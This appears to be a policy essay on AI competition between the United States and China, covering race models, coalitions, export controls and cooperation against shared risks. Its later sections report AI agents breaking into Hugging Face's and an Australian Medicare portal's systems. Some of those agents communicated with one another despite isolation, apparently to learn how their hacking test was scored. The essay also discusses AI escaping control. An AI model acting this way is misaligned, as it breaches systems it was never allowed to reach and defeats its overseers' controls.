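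Neither result allows for rivals who watch each other and respond over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop development at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

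When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, a race at full speed is not stable, because the leader would gain by pausing even if its rival always raced. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one of their examples, a firm has a small lead, right at the limit of what safety research can handle. If the leader slows down and the rival does the same after catching up, both end up better off than if they had raced. If the rival is going to race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make the leader race. Whether the leader uses its lead to be cautious therefore depends on what the rival will do after catching up.

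A leader that does pause may lose its whole lead. In the cooperative outcome, the follower catches up and the two firms then advance side by side at the speed of safety research. Anthropic, by contrast, hopes the American lead will still be growing in 2028. If safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't pause at all, because it would lose too much by waiting.

In this model, secrecy is dangerous because it makes cheating more attractive. The longer a firm can hide its newest models, the further it can get ahead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they wrote about firms that care only about profit. A government that also cared about harm to its citizens should find restraint easier, though one that feared conquest might find it harder.

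*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most pessimistic of these studies, models a race in which a disaster would hit everyone and nearly all the rewards go to the winner. It finds that racing stays rational even if the disaster would be existential. A country that holds back from AI is still exposed to the disaster its rival might cause, so restraint protects it less than under nuclear deterrence, where the threat of a large enough catastrophe is expected to make countries hold back.

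### Would the follower attack?

The followers in these models can race, wait or give up. A real one could also try to wreck the leader's programme.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. They hoped to keep the peace through mutual threats, as in nuclear deterrence. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise the proposal, each side threatens to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres if the other makes a bid for superintelligence. If both believe the threat, neither makes the bid.

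For the threat of sabotage to work, a state has to notice its rival's bid in time, be able to stop it and convince the rival that it would really try. Rendall and colleagues survey the objections. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. Missiles probably would, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless activity in a data centre. The sceptics they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

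Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack, and they think one would be most likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. States have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. For now, policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also makes them slower to worry about losing control of AI.

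A leader that uses its safety margin to pause for six months, with dominance in reach, gives a frightened rival six months to act. This risk is greatest if a lead is as valuable as its strongest advocates expect. If Aschenbrenner is right that the leader could disarm its rival, Beijing would have a strong reason to strike first. China has less reason to attack if, as Fearon argues, nuclear weapons would protect it even from a far more advanced opponent, but then the United States also has less to gain from a lead.

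War could also start by accident. A country's strength in AI is harder to measure than its stock of missiles or aircraft, so two governments could both believe they were the stronger. One might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems. Even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to fire, and a weaker state might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as Dead Hand. A larger American lead would remove some doubt about who was stronger, but it would probably make the weaker side worry more about its deterrent.

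### Can anyone win?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI itself. Racing adds to the third danger because it leaves less time for safety research, draws money and staff away from it, and makes it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work on it together. The outcome may also depend on the least careful developer. A 2020 survey they cite counted 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

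*Superintelligence Strategy* draws a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think like that might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. In the 2013 model, their enmity is above 1, since they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The model does not cover enmity that high, but the pattern in the table suggests that even a large lead would give them little safety.

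Max Tegmark raises a more radical objection in *The Hopium Wars*, where he calls the competition a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, even the winner would lose. The 2013 model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it goes slowly enough. If Tegmark is right, no team can yet make its AI that safe at any speed, so the leader would only be the first to reach disaster.

Amodei and Tegmark therefore disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control such systems. If a few months of extra work would make a big difference, a two-year lead is worth having. Tegmark is prepared to wait another couple of decades, which is longer than any lead anyone has proposed. He wants each country to license AI as it licenses aircraft and medicines. Developers would have to show, with numbers, that a system was safe before releasing it and, for the most dangerous systems,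 before building it. He thinks China and the United States would both do this out of self-interest, just as neither needed a treaty to start testing drugs.

That last step is optimistic because approving a powerful AI may give a country an advantage over its rivals, whereas approving a dangerous drug mostly harms its own patients. Tegmark's premise that control will come too late is also a forecast. But he is right that a lead helps safety only if lack of time is holding safety research back.

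Rendall and colleagues suggest an easier way to gain some of the same protection. No country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI, so a country that finds a way to prevent this has good reason to share it. The United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized firing of nuclear weapons. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

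### Have leaders spent a lead on caution?

If the safety-margin argument is right, people who believe they are ahead should be more willing to slow down. In September 2026, Trump thought the United States was well ahead, yet he argued against slowing down.

American politicians had been arguing this way for some time. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

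Abiri's main objection is that leads disappear too quickly to be worth the sacrifice. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. But in April 2026 CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, which suggests that it had not closed nearly so far. If leads are as brief as Abiri says, Amodei's argument is weaker too, because a country cannot use six months of its lead if the lead lasts only four. Abiri adds that good regulation can speed up innovation, but much of the research behind this concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

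An older case also suggests that leaders don't slow down just because they can. Stafford and colleagues recall that physicists working on the American atomic bomb realised in 1942 that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans, and some worry remained until the first test, in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped to drive the project, but the test went ahead even though Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The decision was not simply reckless, because the physicists had good reason by then to think that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

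AI companies have shown more interest in slowing down than the government has. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk joined Altman in backing Amodei's September call for slower progress. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mostly protect the companies already in front.

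In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

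Those pauses are evidence that a leading company will give up some speed, but they were short. In Amodei's example, the leader uses a quarter of its lead for safety, which would be two months of an eight-month lead. OpenAI's two pauses added up to less than four weeks, and the first paused only part of its training.

It is also not clear that being ahead made these slowdowns possible. When Amodei called for a slowdown, outside testers estimated the American lead at well under the two years he had imagined in 2025. Z.ai, which was behind, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for slightly longer than OpenAI's September halt lasted. Both companies slowed down because of dangers they saw in their own models.

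## Who would belong to a democratic coalition, and who would be left out?

The United States cannot keep a lead in AI alone. It depends on other countries for chips and chipmaking machines, and some of the largest new data centres will be in countries with more spare electricity. Advocates of democratic leadership therefore usually have a group of countries in mind. But the group Washington has assembled includes several autocracies and leaves out some large democracies, because Washington selects members mostly for what they can supply.

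### Amodei's design

The last part of *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes Amodei's idea of a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, and their police and intelligence services would jointly track threats such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons. They would defend one another and ensure they had enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power between them. Shared rules for approving medicines would bring AI-designed drugs to patients sooner, and governments would coordinate economic policy if AI put many people out of work.

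Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include tighter rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, with a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically. They would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI as capable as the government's. Amodei proposes these safeguards because American law mostly lacks them, so the United States would not yet meet the coalition's membership requirements.

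The coalition would grow by making membership attractive and making clear the disadvantages of staying outside, while each country kept full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a country met the standards, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them. The second omission matters more because if the leading member's democracy weakened, as V-Dem's scores suggest America's did in 2025, the others would rely too heavily on its chips and models to expel it.

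### Can a closed group manage a global danger?

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but thinks the international half of the plan is too narrow. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), his reply for the Toda Peace Institute, he argues that a biological weapon made with AI, or an AI that escaped control, would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances.

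Verifying that countries follow rules against such dangers requires seeing what happens wherever the risk is, including in countries the coalition excludes. The rules also need legitimacy, which Ryan thinks they can have only if the states expected to follow them helped write them. He notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. Yet many of them are among the most exposed to these dangers because they have overstretched hospitals and weak cyberdefences.

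Amodei's plan would partly address the problem of exclusion, because any country that met the standards could eventually join. A small group can also agree on rules faster than the UN's 193 members can, and those rules would cover much of the risk from the start, since American companies build most of the leading models. But countries that joined later would have to accept rules written by others, which is Ryan's complaint about legitimacy.

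China is a bigger problem for Amodei's plan, because it is the country whose cooperation on safety matters most and the one least likely to qualify. To join, Beijing would have to give up AI-powered repression, which would change how the Communist Party rules. Amodei offers no lesser membership for a state that would accept safety tests but not political conditions.

As a precedent, Ryan cites the nuclear age, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency included rivals as well as allies. This only partly supports him, because the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to other members, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.

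He proposes four steps:

- Start a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
- Put the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Use the experience of arms control to design checks that work between rivals.
- Give a body broader than any one coalition the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

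The timetable is hard to believe. Ryan himself recalls that negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A UN body able to restrict an American model would need American consent too. Amodei's coalition could probably act sooner, but without China it would not cover the danger from Chinese AI.

### What is Pax Silica?

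The closest thing to a democratic AI coalition is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and infrastructure that AI needs. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

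Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January and India in February. At a summit in June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama joined, as did Kazakhstan, where no president has ever lost an election. Taiwan, a democracy whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, has endorsed the principles in a separate statement but is not a formal signatory, Start Magazine reports.

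Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said that by signing the same document, Israel and Qatar had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies", according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Several of the countries that joined in June fit this criterion for membership. Panama has its canal, Chile and Argentina have lithium, and Helberg announced plans for a zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.

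Pax Silica differs from Amodei's plan on safety. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but a companion declaration to Pax Silica, signed by 35 countries, favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

The members also don't share chips freely. On 15 November 2026 ten of them, including India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, protect them from theft and hostile control, and enforce their own rules more strictly. Five working groups are supposed to turn this into practical cooperation, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The next day, the US Commerce Department's rule on rented chips added a licence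 requirement for sales to Singapore.

In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the ten an exclusive "small circle" and said their attempt to shut China out would raise costs and lose their own companies customers. China has an obvious interest in saying so, but France also objected before the European Union joined, calling Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize" Europe, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. Several governments asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on exports and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were strongly in favour, and the European Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June.

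### Data centres in the Gulf

In May 2025, Trump made deals to supply advanced American chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia and to build data centres there. The plan for the UAE included the largest AI campus outside the United States. Its first project, Stargate UAE, was to open with 200 megawatts of capacity in 2026 and grow to one gigawatt, enough to power a million homes, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. Saudi Arabia set up a company, Humain, which was to receive tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

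OpenAI, which leads the Stargate project, has described its work with other governments as a way to build on "democratic AI rails", Sherwood News reported. Freedom House gives the UAE about 18 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, roughly twice China's score but less than a quarter of America's.

Helen Toner, then interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, discussed the benefits and risks of partnering with the Gulf states in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The main benefit, she said, is that the United States and the Gulf states can build more computing capacity together than the United States could at home. The United States has chips but struggles to get permits and electricity for data centres, while the Gulf states have land, sunlight and oil.

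The risks depend on who controls the sites. Toner had heard people compare them to American military bases, and she thought there might be few drawbacks if the United States really had that much control. The danger grows as the host gains ownership of the chips or a say in who uses them. One worry is China, because Gulf rulers have close personal and business ties with Chinese leaders, and their armed forces have held exercises with China's. The other is the rulers themselves, since the UAE bans political parties, holds mass trials of dissidents and persecutes their families. If computing power will determine national power, as some of the companies making these deals say, the deals give a great deal of it to royal families whose priority is to keep ruling.

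American officials have focused on China. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that inspections and chips that report their location could largely deal with smuggling. Remote use is harder to police, since a Chinese customer can hide behind a shell company. The analyst Georgia Adamson visited one data centre in the UAE and thought many of its controls were robust. She said American cloud companies would operate about 80 percent of the computing capacity going to the country. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule gives sellers another reason to find out who is renting.

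These measures do little to stop the host government from misusing its own share. Gulf states have mostly issued nonbinding strategies and ethical guidelines, according to Tech Policy Press. Egan doubts that the United States could make democracy a condition of sale, because the buyers would refuse. But the United States could forbid particular uses, such as tracking dissidents, without requiring elections. These limits would be hard to enforce, especially because, as Adamson pointed out, nobody gets exported chips back quickly.

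Supporters of the deals say that China will step in if the United States stays out. The Middle East Institute, for example, warns against judging Gulf partners through the "narrow lens" of democracy versus autocracy. The argument about China is weak when applied to chips. Toner told 80,000 Hours that it was "totally disconnected from the reality" of what China could supply, and the forecasts of Huawei's output support her. China could offer the Gulf cheap models and cloud services, but this does not show that the United States has to send so many of its best chips.

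Companies could also build data centres outside the Gulf. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a financial model of data-centre costs to argue that governments in the "free world" can attract more of them, though this might mean changing rules that citizens want to keep. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, lists governments that can act without "bureaucracy or other democratic constraints" among the Gulf's attractions. Companies therefore benefit from building there partly because they avoid objections that voters at home can raise. They also take on a new risk, since Iran has targeted data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, according to Adamson in Broadband Breakfast.

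When a company calls such a project democratic, it is describing the company's origins and perhaps how its model answers questions. Both may matter to a student in Kenya who would otherwise use a censored model. But neither she nor the residents of Abu Dhabi can vote out the people who control the machines.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Washington can cut off American allies' access to American AI models too. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

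The administration feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The order took the new step of applying export law to the mere use of a model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), so a customer could fall under it without receiving any chips or software. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every frontier company.

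On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and cooperate more closely with the government. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

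A government has good reason to worry about a model that can help hackers, but the order distinguished only between Americans and foreigners, so it treated a hospital in Osaka the same way as a hacking unit in Shanghai. The timing was also awkward. When India joined Pax Silica in February, Helberg had said no to "weaponised dependency", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The European Commission signed on 25 June, when no European customer could use Fable 5.

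The practical harm was probably small, since the order was brief and Anthropic's other models kept working. But allies now know that they can lose access to the best American models overnight for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. This undermines Amodei's plan, which relies on the benefits of membership to attract countries. The San Francisco Declaration's signatories later stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to new technology, but they did not guarantee it.

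Owning chips gives a country more protection than renting a model. If Washington ordered access to American models cut off, a Gulf monarchy with its own data centre could still run an open-weight model, while a European democracy that relied on Claude would lose it. In that respect, the autocracy would be the less dependent partner. Europe was already worried about dependence. Shortly before signing Pax Silica, the European Commission adopted a "Technological Sovereignty Package" that included a new law to support chipmaking, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

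### Countries in neither camp

Start Magazine's list of Pax Silica's main members in June leaves out Brazil, Indonesia and every African country. Countries outside the group have more of a voice at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, to assess research on AI and report every year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

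Neither body can make binding rules. The panel may inform governments but not tell them what to do, and the dialogue has no power over chips or models. Even so, the United States objected when the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026. Both bodies grew out of the UN's Global Digital Compact. According to Start Magazine, Helberg thinks the agreement's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" could lead to "synchronized mediocrity".

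The international AI summits give countries another way to take part in AI governance. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the same declaration. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi, the first in the Global South. Their statements are voluntary, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement.

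A separate series of meetings deals with military AI. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 countries that endorsed the outcome of the 2026 meeting, including Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan and Senegal, but not the United States or China. Smaller states can agree on principles without them, but those principles will not restrain the two most advanced militaries.

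These forums still have advantages over a bloc. At the UN, a country can help write rules before deciding whether to accept them. It also doesn't have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, which is useful for governments that trade heavily with both. China is courting the same countries with its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and with models that anyone can download. A government that stays out of both camps can bargain with each.

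Some governments see no need to choose sides. India hosted the New Delhi summit and joined Pax Silica in the same month. It could do both because other countries want access to its huge market and many engineers. Panama and Kazakhstan also had something to trade. A poor country with fragile hospitals, weak cyberdefences and no important minerals has much less to offer a bloc, though it may be among the first to suffer if a dangerous model spreads.

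## Which AI dangers require cooperation between rivals?

A careful country could handle some AI dangers mostly on its own, but others would threaten it however well it behaved, because they start in a rival's laboratories or command posts. One way to sort them is to ask how much danger would remain after a government had done everything sensible at home.

By that test, a country needs a rival's help least against AI-driven cyberattacks and most in a crisis where an accident looks like an attack. Biological weapons made by small groups, loss of control, and AI in nuclear command fall in between.

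Chinese institutions accept in general that rivals need to cooperate on AI dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Chinese research institutes helped to produce, describes the risks as crossing borders and calls for more international coordination. There is little coordination so far, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that participation in joint assessments of frontier risks is limited.

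### Cyberattacks

An attacker in one country can reach computers in another within seconds, and much of the world runs the same software, so a flaw that an AI finds in one place exists in many others. But most defences work regardless of who is attacking. A government can pay people to find flaws using AI, get repairs installed quickly, and disconnect power stations from networks they don't need. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws without needing China's agreement. When a company repairs a widely used program, Chinese users can install the repair too.

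A rival can add help with attackers on its own territory. It can arrest criminals, shut down the servers they rent, and make its AI companies give defenders time to prepare before releasing a model that is good at hacking. There is a modest precedent in the agreements between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) mention in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

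Cooperation is unlikely to go much further, because both governments hack other countries. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive operations. An agreement could cover crime and accidents, but probably not espionage.

### Biological weapons made by small groups

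A pathogen can spread far beyond the country where someone releases it. To stop small groups from making one with AI's help, governments acting alone can require developers to keep weapons-related material out of training data and to build models that refuse dangerous requests. They can make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers' orders. They can also stockpile vaccines and protective equipment in case someone releases a pathogen anyway.

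None of this stops a laboratory abroad from publishing a dangerous model. Once its weights are public, nobody can recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials contributed to a consensus on safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They warned that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping with biological weapons, and that others were close to releasing similar models with open weights. It is uncertain how soon a model could enable a biological attack, since good answers to biology questions don't give anyone a laboratory or the skill to use it. But a group that had both would need only one poorly guarded model and one careless DNA supplier, which could be in any country.

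A rival can therefore put safeguards on its own models before their release and check its own DNA suppliers, which another country's domestic rules cannot do. It has a selfish reason to do both, because an epidemic would harm it too. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) reports that in July 2025 China's state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of extreme risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. International bodies could help countries run comparable tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has already held a workshop on AI.

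### Loss of control

An AI that escapes its developer's control might copy itself to computers in other countries. In June 2026, according to Goldstein, Anthropic warned that when models build their successors, faults that are rare today could become more common and harder to understand until people lose control of the models.

Governments can require laboratories on their own soil to test models, keep risky experiments off the internet and stop when something goes wrong. But American rules would not bind a Chinese laboratory that reached the same stage of development some months later, perhaps in a hurry to catch up, and only the Chinese government could make it take the same precautions.

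Goldstein thinks China is interested in safeguards largely to blunt America's edge. But Chinese authorities also worry about the danger at home. In September 2025, according to Knight and Singer, they published an updated safety framework in which they warned of AI replicating itself beyond human control. The framework is guidance for Chinese companies, so it probably wasn't meant to slow down American ones. But Knight and Singer add that Beijing has so far talked about AI risks more than it has acted on them.

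### AI in nuclear command

If software that analyses radar and satellite data mistook a rocket test for an attack, the country using it might fire on a rival that had done nothing, and the rival would probably fire back.

Each nuclear state can reduce the risk of a software error leading to a nuclear launch by keeping people in charge of any decision to fire, and by protecting its weapons well enough that it never has to fire in a hurry. Both steps make sense whatever its rivals do. But even if the United States takes them, it is still exposed to errors in Chinese or Russian software. To reduce that danger, it can only try to persuade those governments to take the same steps and to show that they have.

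The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which an international commission on military AI has also recommended. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* mentions only this commitment, but Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed not to put AI into nuclear command systems. The wider promise would do more to reduce the risk, because a president who controls the final decision could still base it on an AI's false alarm.

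### When an accident looks like an attack

A government that finds an intruder in its networks has to work out who sent it and why. AI agents make this harder because they can break into systems that nobody told them to attack. OpenAI's agents did so twice in the summer of 2026.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and five days after the announcement OpenAI said its own models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents taking a test of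 hacking skills had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI was slow to warn Hugging Face partly because it did not know what its agents had done. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials, and only then realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into accounts on four services.

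The other case took much longer to become public. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
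|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

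The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The damage appears to have been small, as Albanese said that nobody was believed to have obtained personal information at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

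Australia is an American ally, OpenAI offered to help, and the portal held statistics. Suppose instead that a Chinese company's agent had entered an American air-defence network during a confrontation over Taiwan. American officials would have had hours or days to respond, and the obvious explanation would have been that China was preparing to attack. They could have reduced the danger by keeping good records of it and delaying any retaliation. But only China could have told them that the intrusion was an accident and whether it was over.

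A government that had ordered the attack might tell them the same thing, so a notice has to be credible as well as fast. It would be more credible if it included details the victim could check against its own records, such as times and affected accounts, and showed that the agent had stopped. Even honest parties can disagree about what happened. The Record noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in.

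Outside investigators can add credibility, but their work takes time. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential information, although the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they flagged in the text. METR, which employs two of the three, has since proposed narrower initial investigations to establish basic facts sooner, The Decoder reports. Chinese officials might still distrust Americans who did their research in OpenAI's offices, so rivals would have to agree on the investigators in advance.

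A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have sped up the warning to Hugging Face, because American officials could not have passed on information that OpenAI itself did not have. For such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its companies monitor their agents and report accidents quickly. Someone would also have to be on hand to receive the warnings, since an inbox that an agency checks once a day would be too slow.

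### What can rivals share safely?

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks to consider before working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could make the most advanced AI more capable in general.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both sides use.

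Bucknall and colleagues applied these criteria to four kinds of work and judged two of them easier for rivals to cooperate on. The first is research on verification, because confirming a claim about a model need not reveal anything new about it. The second is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly puts into words what everyone already knows. Shared computing facilities are harder because a rival could use them to build dangerous systems, and joint tests of models are harder because a serious test of hacking ability may expose sensitive information. These are expert judgements that nobody has tested by experiment, and Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation on the harder kinds.

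Knight and Singer think rivals can cooperate even on testing if they discuss how to look for dangers but don't share what they find. Their example is a trial that measures whether AI helps people of varying expertise make dangerous compounds. American and Chinese scientists could compare ways to run it safely, using harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, but would not exchange the biological details or the techniques that got a model to help. On safeguards, Knight and Singer would similarly have rivals discuss the filters placed around a model but not its inner workings.

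The table combines their proposals with those of Bucknall and colleagues.

| Subject | What rivals could share | What each would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How to design a test and run it safely | Ways to draw out dangerous abilities |
| Safeguards | Filters and limits on use outside the model | Access to the model's inner workings |
| Incidents | What happened, when and to whom | Details of the victim's defences |
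| Risk thresholds | How capable a model must be before developers take extra precautions | Secret intelligence about threats |
| Verification research | Openly published ways to check a claim | Chip designs and data-centre security |

Safety filters would benefit from more work in both countries. Knight and Singer complain that today's safeguards fail against skilled attackers yet block legitimate users. In July, filters hindered Hugging Face's staff when they asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack. The staff turned to an open-weight model, which was Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

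The Singapore consensus has a similar list of things that rivals could share. Its contributors, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, thought companies and countries could cooperate on risk thresholds, incident reports and some verification methods without losing much competitive advantage. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. Their list also includes some risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues treat more cautiously. The consensus does not bind any government, and its contributors did not agree on which research should come first. Still, it is evidence that employees of rival companies can agree on what is safe to discuss.

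Sharing could help each side learn from the other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) pointed out that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from how that had worked.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links, the American devices that lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, are the best-known precedent for helping a rival with safety. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks. The early devices were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

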